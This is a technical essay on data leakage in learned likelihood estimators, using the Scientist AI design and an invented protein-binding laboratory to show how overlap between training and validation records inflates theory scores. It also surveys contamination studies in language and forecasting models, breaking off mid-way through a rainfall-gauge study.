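# Keeping validation data out of the training set of a learned likelihood estimator

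## The parts of the system and the data each may see

A learned likelihood estimator is a neural network that approximates how probable a set of observations would be if a given theory were true. Some proposed AI systems pair one with a theory generator, a second model that suggests explanations of the data, and keep the theories that combine a high prior with a high estimated likelihood. The usual way to test these theories is to set aside some records at the start, called validation data, and compare the theories with them at the end. Validation data are useful only if they have influenced neither the theories nor the estimator, since an estimator trained on them would repeat its own errors in the check.

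Scientist AI is a prominent proposal of this kind from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on design papers. The two main ones, from February 2025 and mid-2026, differ in ways that affect how data is handled.

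### Theories and their probabilities

The example throughout is an invented laboratory that studies how small compounds bind to one protein. It has run 300 experiments, each with 40 assays (standardised laboratory tests), for a total of 12,000 assay records. Each record lists the compound, its concentration, the acidity of the solution and whether the compound bound. The 40 records from one experiment share a day, a batch of protein and an instrument setting. The laboratory wants an AI system to work out why some compounds bind and others do not.

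A theory is a candidate explanation that makes some observations more probable than others. Under theory A, the protein has one pocket, and a compound binds if it fits. Theory B adds a second pocket that opens only in acidic solution. Neither theory determines the outcome of a single test, because samples contain impurities and measurements contain errors, but each assigns a probability to every outcome. For example, a bulky compound binding in acid would be unlikely under A but unsurprising under B.

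How far to believe B over A depends first on the prior, the probability a theory has before anyone looks at the data. In Scientist AI the prior rewards brevity. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, let it fall exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write the theory down: each extra bit halves the prior, and ten extra bits cost a factor of 1,024. Then comes the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The posterior is the probability of the theory once the data are in, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the product of the other two:

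posterior(theory | data) ∝ prior(theory) × likelihood(data | theory)

Suppose B takes three more bits to write down than A, so its prior is one eighth as large, but B makes the results of one experiment sixteen times as probable. After that experiment, the posterior favours B by two to one. A Bayesian system still uses both. If B gives an untested compound a 0.9 chance of binding and A gives it 0.3, the system weights these predictions by two thirds and one third and reports 0.7. Bengio and his co-authors value this averaging for safety, because a system that commits to one of several good explanations can be confidently wrong.

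### Why a network has to estimate the likelihood

The laboratory could perhaps compute the likelihood exactly for theory A. Theory B is harder because nobody recorded whether the second pocket was open in a given test, so the laboratory has to sum the probability of the result over both possibilities. If all 40 tests in an experiment have such a hidden condition, and the conditions affect one another with no structure to exploit, the exact sum has 2^40 terms, about 1.1 trillion. Real theories leave much more unobserved than one yes-or-no condition per test.

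Older methods can also approximate such sums. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, moves randomly among the possibilities and averages over those it visits. Bengio and colleagues consider these methods too slow and often inaccurate for their purpose. They prefer to do the slow computation once, in training a network that then answers each query quickly. The idea predates Scientist AI. One version is *Sequential Neural Likelihood*, which Papamakarios, Sterratt and Murray published in 2019. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on planning experiments with the help of language models, cites it.

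Such a network will make errors, and with real assays nobody can look up the right answer. Benchmarks can avoid this problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) measures how far language models' beliefs diverge from those of an exact Bayesian reasoner, and introduces ProteinWorld, a configurable simulation of scientific discovery, for testing repeated rounds of inference. The laboratory has no exact reasoner to compare with, so it can learn about its estimator's errors on real compounds only from real records.

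### Cross-entropy

Likelihoods of large datasets are absurdly small numbers, so practitioners work with cross-entropy instead: the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the data. The two carry the same information. The likelihood of *N* records is a product, in which each record contributes its probability given the theory and the records before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Dividing by *N* and changing the sign gives the cross-entropy *H*, so that

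*H* = −(1/*N*) log₂ likelihood, or likelihood = 2^(−*NH*)

A lower cross-entropy means that the data look more probable. In the experiment above, say A has a cross-entropy of 0.8 bits per record and B has 0.7. Over 40 records, the likelihoods are 2^−32 for A and 2^−28 for B, so B's is 16 times as large, which is the ratio used earlier.

The factor *N* in the exponent multiplies the average error per record by the number of records. Over all 12,000 records, an error of one thousandth of a bit per record, always in the same direction, adds up to 12 bits and shifts the odds between two theories by a factor of 4,096. That is more than the penalty for ten extra bits of description. Random errors in both directions largely cancel, but an estimator that consistently favours one theory can overturn the ranking even if its estimate for each record looks almost perfect.

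Training a probabilistic network usually means adjusting its parameters to lower the cross-entropy on its training data, the same measure that later ranks the theories. On fresh records, the expected cross-entropy equals the unavoidable randomness of the process plus a penalty for the distance between the estimated and true probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This interpretation does not hold for records used in training.

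### The 2025 design and its loop

The 2025 paper describes Scientist AI as having two parts. A world model generates theories in the form of causal explanations, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of the answer, averaged over the theories. Both are neural networks that work from a static dataset, with no feedback from the outside world.

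The world model learns from a score, because nobody has a collection of good theories to train it on. One candidate method is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a given reward. Here the reward is the prior times the likelihood. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to mapping all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where altitude stands for the probability of a theory.

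In this design, the inference machine is itself a network under training. According to the paper, theories and data at scale each cover only some aspects of the world, so the likelihoods involve intractable sums, and the inference machine may have to estimate them. This creates a feedback loop. The world model proposes a theory, and the inference machine estimates how probable the data are under it. That estimate, multiplied by the prior, determines whether the world model will produce more theories like it. The favoured theories then shape the inference machine's further training, partly through synthetic records that the world model makes from them. If the inference machine overestimates how probable the data are under some theory, the world model learns to favour similar theories, and later estimates may build on that error.

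Bengio and his co-authors say that estimation errors will affect which theories are kept, and they regard the effect as mostly useful. A theory that demands a lot of computation often gives high probability to only a few configurations of the data. An inference machine with limited computing power will fail to find those configurations, underestimate the likelihood, and so rank the theory lower. They offer this as a reason why chemistry exists alongside quantum physics. For large molecules, the exact equations are useless to anyone who cannot solve them, so a rougher theory whose predictions take less computation is preferred.

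The argument from limited computation is persuasive for errors in one direction, but an estimator can also overrate a theory, and the argument gives no protection against that. The paper's more general remedies are confidence intervals around the network's outputs and more computing power. In the ideal limit, the training objective has a single optimum, the correct posterior, and the loop does no damage. A working system will always fall short of that limit, and somebody has to measure by how much.

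### The 2026 design: one fixed dataset

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) renames the parts and sets stricter rules. Its Predictor, which serves as the estimator, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its Explainer serves as the generator but works in smaller pieces. It proposes latent statements, which are claims nobody has directly observed that might explain the case at hand.

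For the query "compound 212 binds in acidic solution", the Explainer might propose the latent statement "a second pocket opens in acid". Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.3, and binding a probability of 0.8 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. The combined answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. In practice the system samples several sets of latent statements and averages the results. During training, the same proposals let the Predictor learn about claims that no record states outright. The truth values always come from the Predictor, since the Explainer is, in the authors' words, "not an independent source of truth".

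*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, compares this to an untrusted prover and a trustworthy verifier. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided the estimator weighs them neutrally. The arrangement therefore depends almost entirely on the estimator. The overview uses "neutral" to mean having no preference about how the world turns out, but a network with no such preference can still overrate a theory that fits the records it has memorised.

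The target of training is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, given a prior P₀ and one fixed dataset Dₙ of *n* records. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* states that the training signal depends entirely on how well the Predictor's probabilities match the dataset it received.

By definition, Pₙ treats every record in Dₙ as true, so an ideal Predictor should assign each of those records a probability of 1 under both theory A and theory B. We can therefore use its likelihood estimates to compare the two theories only on records outside Dₙ.

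Whether the design keeps any records outside is hard to say. The term "held-out" does not occur in the paper. "Validation" does, but only in unrelated senses, such as the flattering validation that chatbots give to vulnerable users. On the handling of data, Bengio and colleagues specify the following:

- The dataset stays fixed for the whole training run, and observations made after deployment can enter only a later run.
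- The choice between checkpoints, the saved versions of the network from different moments in training, depends only on metrics derived from that dataset.
- The Scaffold, the code that decides which predictions to release, may use calibration metrics on the same dataset (do statements given 70% turn out true 70% of the time?) and "static evaluation suites".

They do not specify whether any part of the dataset is kept out of the parameter updates, where the records in the evaluation suites come from, whether those records may overlap with the dataset, or who may look at the results.

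The checkpoint rule has a different purpose, which is to avoid rewarding a Predictor for steering events towards its own forecasts. Developers would give that reward if they picked versions by their accuracy after deployment. Using a portion of the dataset set aside before training to pick versions would satisfy the rule, since that portion is as fixed as the rest. However, the Predictor would then approach the posterior on the remaining records, which is a less informed target.

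The paper measures error as distance from Pₙ, which may make a held-out portion of the data seem unnecessary. It argues that this turns generalising from training to deployment into an optimisation problem, which more computing power can solve. But nobody can compute Pₙ for a dataset of any substantial size, so the distance can't be measured directly. The paper also grants that its theorems do not settle whether Pₙ reflects the relevant hazards. Fresh records test together whether the estimator is close to Pₙ and whether Pₙ reflects those hazards. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong with at least one of the two, but not which.

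### Who may see what

Neither paper assigns records to separate purposes, so a laboratory that wants a trustworthy check has to divide the records among four purposes itself.

| Purpose of the records | Who or what may use them | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the likelihood estimator | The estimator's training run; the theory generator and the developers may read them too | Citing the estimator's scores on these records as evidence for a theory |
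| Generating theories | The theory generator; the estimator, to score theories | Training the estimator on them |
| Choosing between trained versions | The developers, or a script that compares versions | Training either model on them; showing them to the theory generator |
| The final check | An evaluator, after the theories and the estimator are final | Any earlier use by anyone |

Machine-learning textbooks usually call the records used to choose between versions a "validation set" and the records used for the final check a "test set". Here "validation data" means the records used for the final check. Records used to choose the winning version have influenced the estimator, even if it was never trained on them.

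The estimator has to process the validation data to score a theory on them, but its parameters should be fixed by then, and the scores should not go back to people who are still making choices. Its training data also depend on how it was built. In the short term, the 2025 paper proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model. The estimator's training data then include everything that model was trained on, including any of the laboratory's assays that were already published. The 2026 design starts the Predictor from scratch, which at least makes a complete list of its training data conceivable.

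Dividing the laboratory's 300 experiments evenly among the four purposes leaves 75 for each. The most obvious way to save data is to train the estimator on the same records that the theory generator works from. If the laboratory does this, the final check can still be valid for the theories that reach it, but the estimated likelihoods that decided which theories got that far would be unreliable. A good theory that the estimator wrongly ranked low would never be checked.

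## How overlap spoils a check

An estimator's error on a theory is the estimated log-likelihood of some records minus their true log-likelihood. When the laboratory compares theories A and B, the difference between the two errors matters:

estimated log ratio = true log ratio + error(B) − error(A)

Logarithms from here on are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the estimator overestimates B's log-likelihood by 3 nats and gets A's right, it multiplies the odds of B against A by about 20.

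To detect such errors, the laboratory compares the estimator's probabilities with real outcomes that should not have influenced training. If some of those outcomes did influence it, fitted noise, memorised outcomes or selection can hide the errors.

### Fitted noise

Suppose the laboratory measures how strongly each compound binds and fits a linear formula with *p* = 20 coefficients to *n* = 100 measurements. Each measurement is a true linear value plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Someone who knew the true coefficients would have an expected squared error of 1 on any record, whether or not the fit used it. Squared error can stand in for cross-entropy here because the log-likelihood of a record is a constant minus half its squared error.

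The usual method, least squares, picks the coefficients that bring the formula closest to the measurements. Picture the 100 noise values as an arrow in a space of 100 dimensions, with an expected squared length of 1 along each. Adjusting 20 coefficients lets the fit absorb the part of the arrow that lies in 20 of those dimensions, but leaves the part in the other 80. The remaining squared errors therefore add up to 80 on average, or 1 − *p*/*n* = 0.8 per record.

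Now the laboratory measures the same 100 compounds again. The new noise contributes 100 to the total squared error. The formula was partly fitted to the old noise, which is unrelated to the new noise, and this adds another 20. The total is 120, or 1 + *p*/*n* = 1.2 per record. With σ² as the noise variance, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the gap per record between this error and the error on the original measurements as 2σ²*p*/*n*, which is exact for least squares.

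If a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the outcomes in the check comes from the training data, the expected squared error in the check is

0.8*f* + 1.2(1 − *f*) = 1.2 − 0.4*f*

The true formula would score 1, so the fitted formula's excess error is 0.2. With an overlap of one quarter, the fitted formula scores 1.1 on the check, which is only half of the excess. With an overlap of one half, it scores 1.0, the same as the true formula. With more overlap, it appears better than the true formula.

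The fitted formula's log-likelihood is on average 10 nats above the true formula's on the 100 training records, and 10 nats below it on 100 fresh outcomes. In general the difference is *p*/2 in each direction. This can distort the ranking of theories, because some have more coefficients to fit than others. Suppose theory A needs 4 coefficients and theory B needs 20, and both can express the true relationship. On the training records B scores an average of 8 nats above A, equivalent to odds of about 3,000 to 1, only because it has more coefficients that can fit noise. On fresh outcomes B scores an average of 8 nats below A.

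Efron's optimism theorem also covers neural networks, even though they are not linear formulas. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) states it for squared error and any fitting procedure. The expected gap between the error on new outcomes and the error on the training outcomes, at the same inputs, is twice the average covariance between each training outcome and its fitted value. The more a prediction moves with the outcome used to train it, the larger the gap. A network that reproduces every training outcome exactly has an error of 0 on those outcomes and an expected error of 2 on repeat measurements.

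Patil and his co-authors point out that some networks of this kind predict well at new inputs, with an error that approaches the noise level as the data grow. But even for the best of them, a check on the training records gives 0 when the correct figure is at least 1. For least squares, the gap between the two figures is wider at new inputs. In the laboratory's example, it grows from 0.40 to 0.45 under Rosset and Tibshirani's formula for normally distributed inputs.

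### Memorised outcomes

A large network can also memorize outcomes from its training data. When a memorized record appears again, the network gives the recorded outcome a high probability regardless of which theory is in the input.

Take ten yes/no binding tests that all turn out as the good theory predicts. The good theory gives each of these outcomes a probability of 0.8, and the bad theory gives each 0.2. An estimator that has never seen the outcomes and gets both theories right finds a log-likelihood ratio of

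10 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.9 nats

in favour of the good theory, which is odds of about a million to one. Now suppose the estimator has memorised five of the outcomes and gives each a probability of 0.99 under either theory. Those five contribute ln(0.99/0.99) = 0. The ratio halves to 6.9 nats, and the odds fall to about a thousand to one. If the estimator has memorised all ten, the ratio is zero and the check cannot separate the theories at all.

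On a memorised record, the estimator overrates the good theory by 0.21 nats and the bad one by 1.60. The difference, ln 4, is exactly the evidence that the record should have provided. The cross-entropy under the good theory, however, improves from 0.22 to 0.01 nats per record. A developer who judged the estimator by its cross-entropy on these records would therefore rate it highest when it was useless for comparing theories.

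Memorisation can also be partial. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes contamination in language models' forecasts about companies with two quantities: how much of an outcome the model has stored, and how strongly the stored content affects its forecasts. A stored outcome does no harm if it never affects the forecast. Suppose, however, that the estimator puts a weight *m* on the memorised outcome and 1 − *m* on the theory's prediction. With *m* = 0.5, the good theory's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the bad theory's from 0.2 to 0.6. The evidence per record drops from 1.39 nats to 0.41, a loss of 71%. Even with *m* = 0.1, the loss is 22%. The loss is out of proportion to the weight because the bad theory's probability starts lower and therefore rises more.

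Trained models do behave like this. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered the market information given to five trading agents built on a language model, and the worst agent left 82% of its predictions unchanged. Some of those predictions may have been right to stay the same, so the figure may overstate how much the agent was reciting.

The laboratory cannot rely on telling the estimator to disregard what it remembers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine language models and questions about past events. Even with the instruction, 52% of the gap in forecasting performance remained between questions whose answers the models could have seen and questions whose answers they could not. Reading the models' written reasoning did not help much, because forecasts were still too good when the reasoning did not mention later events.

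### Selection

The theory generator searches for theories with a high estimated likelihood. Even if the estimator's errors average to zero over all theories, they will not average to zero over the theories the generator finds, because it is more likely to find theories whose likelihood is overestimated.

Suppose a thousand theories are equally good, and the estimator's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 nats. The highest-scoring theory then has an expected error of about 6.5 nats, which inflates its odds by a factor of roughly 650. The expected error grows as the search covers more theories, from 3.1 nats with ten theories to 9.7 with a million.

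Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, call this the optimizer's curse or maximization bias. The program estimates the value of each action, picks the action with the highest estimate, and treats that estimate as the action's value. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several unbiased estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. The standard remedy, double Q-learning, trains two estimators, one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second does not systematically overrate the action the first selected. Its estimate tends to fall somewhat below the value of the best action, because the first estimator may have picked a worse one.

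The remedy depends on the two estimators having different errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) discusses a popular version in which the second estimator is a delayed copy of the first. The copy's errors remain correlated with the original's, and overestimation persists. The paper's own algorithm trains two estimators on separate samples of experience, and it reduced overestimation further across 57 Atari games. The samples were only approximately separate because both came from one shared store. An earlier checkpoint of the laboratory's estimator is therefore a poor choice for checking that estimator.

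If the laboratory scores the winning theory again with the same estimator on the same records, it gets the same number, including the error. Training a second estimator on those records helps only with errors from the training run, such as those caused by random starting values, because both estimators will have fitted the same noise in the records.

Drug discovery offers a close parallel to the theory generator, in programs that search for molecules with a high score from a learned model. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, re-examined a 2019 experiment by Renz and colleagues, who had divided each of three datasets into two halves and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active:

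- one on the first half, whose score guided the search;
- one on the first half again, with a different random seed;
- one on the second half.

The guiding score rose as the search went on, while the two control scores reached much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the guiding model.

Langevin and his co-authors disagree about the cause. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training anything, added close variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and found that the classifiers' scores already differed on these molecules, which no search had produced. For one protein, the molecules that the guiding model scored highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, got less than 0.2 from the model trained on the other half. The datasets were small, with fewer than 850 molecules each and in one case only 40 active ones. When the team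 built two tasks on which the classifiers' scores agreed from the start, the search no longer drove the scores far apart.

This means that much of the problem does not come from the search algorithms, but it does not make the guiding score more reliable. The guiding model overrated some molecules from the beginning, and a search for high scores brings those molecules to the top, which is enough to produce the optimizer's curse. The experiment also shows why the data have to be separate. On the molecules set aside, the guiding model's average disagreement with the model trained on the other half of the data grew as the guiding score rose, while its disagreement with the model that differed only in its random seed did not.

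Even a separately trained model has limits as a check. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) warns that a learned stand-in for the real process gives only an approximate evaluation, and that some generated candidates can get misleading scores from it. The final check therefore needs real outcomes as well as the separate model's scores.

### The split likelihood ratio theorem

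If the check records are independent of the training records, there is a guarantee that holds however the rival theory was found. It comes from Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Universal Inference*. Divide the records into D₁, for training, and D₀, for the check. Let θ* be the true theory and θ̂ a rival that the system picks using D₁ alone. Write L₀(θ) for the probability of the outcomes in D₀ under theory θ. Then for any α between 0 and 1,

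P( L₀(θ̂) / L₀(θ*) ≥ 1/α ) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, in at most 5% of cases are the check records 20 or more times as probable under the rival as under the true theory.

1. Take a rival ψ that is fixed in advance. To get the expected ratio, weight each possible set of outcomes *y* by its true probability *p**(*y*) and add up: Σ *p**(*y*) × *p*ψ(*y*)/*p**(*y*) = Σ *p*ψ(*y*). The true probabilities cancel. What remains is a sum of the rival's own probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.
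2. The actual rival θ̂ depends on D₁, so hold D₁ fixed, which fixes θ̂ too. Step 1 now applies, provided that the outcomes in D₀ still follow *p** once D₁ is fixed. This is where the proof needs independence. The expected ratio is then at most 1 for every possible D₁, and so also on average.
3. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20, or its average would be higher. This is Markov's inequality.

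The theorem holds however the system arrived at θ̂, even if the generator tried a million theories on D₁ and the estimator memorised every record in it. It also holds for any number of records. In *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, Shi and Drton (2024) present the same proof in terms of e-values, which are non-negative quantities whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

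The guarantee only partly holds for a learned likelihood. The numerator can come from any model whose probabilities add up to 1, but the denominator has to be the true theory's actual likelihood or a value at least as large. If the estimator underestimates the true theory's log-likelihood on D₀ by 1 nat, the bound rises from 5% to 13.6%, and splitting the data doesn't prevent this.

D₀ and D₁ can be dependent even when no record appears in both. The 40 assays from one of the laboratory's experiments share a batch of protein, so if 20 of them land on each side of the split, D₁ carries information about D₀. In *Universal inference for variance components*, Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad (2025) keep the guarantee for correlated measurements in genetics by replacing the likelihood of D₀ with its likelihood conditional on D₁. This requires a correct model, under each theory, of how the records depend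 on one another, which the laboratory may not have.

The conditional version also explains why a duplicate adds no evidence. Given that the training data contain a record, an exact copy shows the same outcome with probability 1 under every theory, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1. An estimator that gives a memorised outcome a probability near 1 under both theories is therefore right, conditional on the training data. The laboratory would be wrong to count ten such records as ten independent tests.

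### Full overlap

When D₀ and D₁ are the same records, fixing D₁ leaves nothing random in D₀, and step 2 of the proof fails. A simple case shows how much damage this does. Let each record consist of *d* measured properties, each with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The true hypothesis gives the correct mean for every property. The rival uses the averages of the *n* records themselves, the values that fit those records best. The log-likelihood ratio then works out as

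ln( L(θ̂) / L(θ*) ) = (*n*/2) × (squared distance between the sample averages and the true means)

Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing*, note that *n* times this squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of *d* squared standard normal variables. So twice the log ratio is chi-square as well, with an average of *d*. The theorem's 5% threshold, a ratio of 20, corresponds to 2 ln 20 = 5.99 on this scale. Anyone who applies that threshold to the overlapping data will reject the true hypothesis this often:

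| Number of fitted means, *d* | True hypothesis rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The rival's average advantage does not depend on the number of records, so collecting more data does not help. With *d* = 10, the rival scores 5 nats higher than the truth on average. If the laboratory instead computes the averages from one half of the records and compares the hypotheses on the other half, the rival scores 5 nats lower than the truth on average, and the rejection rate stays below 1% for every *d*.

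The theorem does not apply to the first two rows of the table either, even though their rejection rates stay within 5%. Under full overlap the expected ratio is infinite for every *d*, including 1 and 2, whereas the proof needs it to be at most 1. The rates stay within 5% because Markov's inequality is a worst-case bound. It allows for a ratio that is either 0 or exactly 20, and real ratios spread out much more, which leaves a margin. With one fitted mean, overlap uses up only part of this margin. With two, it uses up all of it, because the chance that the ratio exceeds any value *r* is exactly 1/*r*. With three or more, the rejection rate exceeds 5%. A developer who tried a leaky check on a toy problem with one or two parameters would therefore see nothing wrong.

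Partial overlap does less harm in this example. If the training and check sets are equally large and *d* = 10, the true hypothesis is rejected about 3% of the time when a quarter of the check records come from the training set, 13% when half do and 38% when three quarters do. These figures hold for a rival that can adjust only ten averages.

For a more flexible rival, one shared record can be enough to spoil the check. Shi and Drton describe a classic example, a mixture of two normal distributions whose widths can differ. One distribution can be centred on a single training record and made ever narrower, while the other covers the rest of the data. The probability density at that record then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood ratio in any check that includes the record. This cannot happen with yes/no outcomes, because no probability exceeds 1. If the true theory gives an outcome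 a probability of 0.2, memorising that outcome adds at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to the rival's log-likelihood ratio.

One could also accept the overlap and raise the threshold to compensate. The classical likelihood ratio test does this, using 18.3 instead of 5.99 when *d* = 10, and in the example above it rejects a true hypothesis exactly 5% of the time. But the correction requires knowing how the ratio behaves when the hypothesis is true. Shi and Drton describe how long it took to work this out when testing whether data come from one normal distribution or a mixture of two. Statisticians proposed chi-square approximations in the 1970s. In 1985 John Hartigan conjectured that, even in a simple version of the problem, the ratio keeps growing as records accumulate, and the full proof came only in 2004. Nobody has a comparable result for a large neural network combined with a theory generator.

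The split avoids the need for one but makes the check less precise. In the example with normal noise and many fitted means, Wasserman and colleagues find that the range of hypotheses that pass the check has about four times the squared radius of the classical range. Dunn and colleagues reduce this to about one and a half times by averaging the ratio over many random splits.

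## How large the effect is in trained models

The calculations so far assumed a degree of memorisation. Researchers have measured it, mostly in language models and time-series forecasting models, either by training a network with and without the test data or by using a released network whose training files are public. None of these experiments couples the network to a theory generator, so they measure how training on a record changes that record's estimated likelihood, but not the further inflation that selection would cause.

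### Copies of a test set in a language model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. This makes it a likelihood estimator for text, though it takes no theory as input. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch on educational web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which holds 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so additional copies replaced web text. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so one copy is 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest model's.

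For each number of copies, the team fitted a curve to the cross-entropy on the test set:

loss = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training. As *C* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so *E* is the estimated lower limit on the loss. With clean training, *E* was 3.594 nats per token, equivalent to a typical probability of 2.7% for the correct token. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a lower loss than this limit. With 316 copies, *E* fell to 0.0347, equivalent to a typical probability of 97%.

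Cross-entropy changed long before the models could solve any problems. With up to 10 copies of the problems in the training set, the models solved almost none, about the same as the clean models. Around 100 copies, the score jumped to its ceiling. When the team reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the scores fell back to between 0 and 0.04%, because the models had memorized the solutions.

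The result for a single copy is harder to interpret because one copy of MATH also shows a model 5,000 solutions in the benchmark's format, which should lower its loss on new problems of the same kind. The rewording test cannot separate this effect from memorisation, because models trained with one copy solved almost none of the problems even in their original wording. Fine-tuning models on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on altered test problems in 14 of 17 conditions, by up to 2.8 nats, which is some evidence that format matters. Holding out part of the test set from all training would have settled the question. The floor of 3.594 is also an extrapolation from five small models with one training run each, so it may not hold for larger models or other training data.

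In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for program code, to recognise functions with security flaws. They added between 20% and 100% of the test records to the training data and trained for ten passes through the data. With 20% leaked, the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed flaws and false alarms) rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and the rise was nearly linear up to full leakage. This is roughly what one would expect if the model classifies the leaked records almost perfectly and the others as well as before. But F1 depends only on the model's final yes or no, so the experiment does not show how much the likelihoods changed.

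### Repetition, model size and forgetting

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) included the comparison that the MATH experiment lacks. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and removed near-duplicates. They withheld 10,000 questions from the training data and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times. The gap in accuracy between inserted and withheld questions measures the effect of training on those particular questions.

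A model with 774 million parameters, trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter, answered 49% of the withheld questions correctly. It answered 65% of the questions it had seen 4 times, 81% of those it had seen 12 times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. A single copy of 10,000 questions makes up only 0.003% of that model's training data.

Larger models gained more from the same leak. With 7 billion training tokens, four repetitions of the leaked data added 5 percentage points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Longer training reduced the gain. Twelve repetitions added 18 points for the smaller model when it trained on twice the standard amount of text, but gave no measurable advantage at fifteen times the standard amount.

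The effect shrinks with further training because models forget. In a long run with the questions inserted early, the gap in cross-entropy peaked and then shrank as the model trained on new text. After five times the standard amount of further training, the model was no more accurate on questions it had seen 144 times than on withheld ones. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, four repetitions raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting, but a statistically significant difference remained at 144 repetitions, possibly because the groups of questions differed.

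Weight decay, a routine step that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, accounts for part of this forgetting. With learning rate γ and decay rate λ, each later step multiplies the contribution of an earlier update by 1 − γλ, so after enough steps the contribution almost disappears. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than this product suggests. They used the product to estimate that Llama 3 405B, a much larger model, has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data, but the estimate doesn't show that it has forgotten the rest.

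The paper applies the phrase "completely forgotten" to accuracy. A small gap in cross-entropy can remain after the gap in accuracy has closed, because a multiple-choice answer changes only when a different option becomes the most probable. Forgetting also depended on new data. When the team kept training on the same 100 million tokens, the gap in cross-entropy levelled off above zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues also saw forgetting on MATH when they trained models for up to 16 times the standard length, always on new text. The extra training lowered the loss on MATH for models with few copies of the test set, but raised it for models with many copies, because the new text diluted what they had memorised. The change from lower to higher loss came at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

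*The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 workshop paper, examines why leakage has a large effect in some experiments and a negligible one in others. Schaeffer and colleagues cite it for the idea that memorisation depends on the leaked data's share of the corpus. *Hubble* (2025) supports this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The models trained on the smaller corpus were better at memorising a password that appeared once.

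### Rain gauges in a released model

In the experiments above, the researchers introduced the leak themselves. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied an existing leak in the training data of Chronos, a family of forecasting models. These models convert measurements into tokens and predict them like text, so they assign each outcome an explicit probability. Their released training files contain daily rainfall from one group of American gauges but not from neighbouring gauges in the same national network.

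Yang and colleagues took about 300 windows of 576 consecutive days from each group, all from 2010 to 2014. Four Chronos models predicted the last 64 days of each window from the first 512. For the first group, the team compared the records with the training files day by day, found exact matches for 299 of 300 windows, and dropped the other one. For the second group, they had to rely on the list of datasets in the files. They decided against a comparison with rain that fell after the models' release because those windows were about 10 nats easier to predict, twice the difference between the two main groups, for reasons unrelated to leakage.

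If memorisation had helped, the windows in the training files would have had a lower cross-entropy. It was in fact 4.4 to 5.0 nats higher, on an average of about 130 nats per window. One possible reason is that the rainfall at these gauges is harder to predict. As a measure of difficulty, *d*, the team divided the average daily rainfall in the 64 days to be predicted by the average day-to-day change in the 512 days before. No model is involved in this ratio, which was about 5% higher for the gauges in the training files. They then fitted

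cross-entropy = α + β × (1 if in the training files, 0 if not) + γ × *d*

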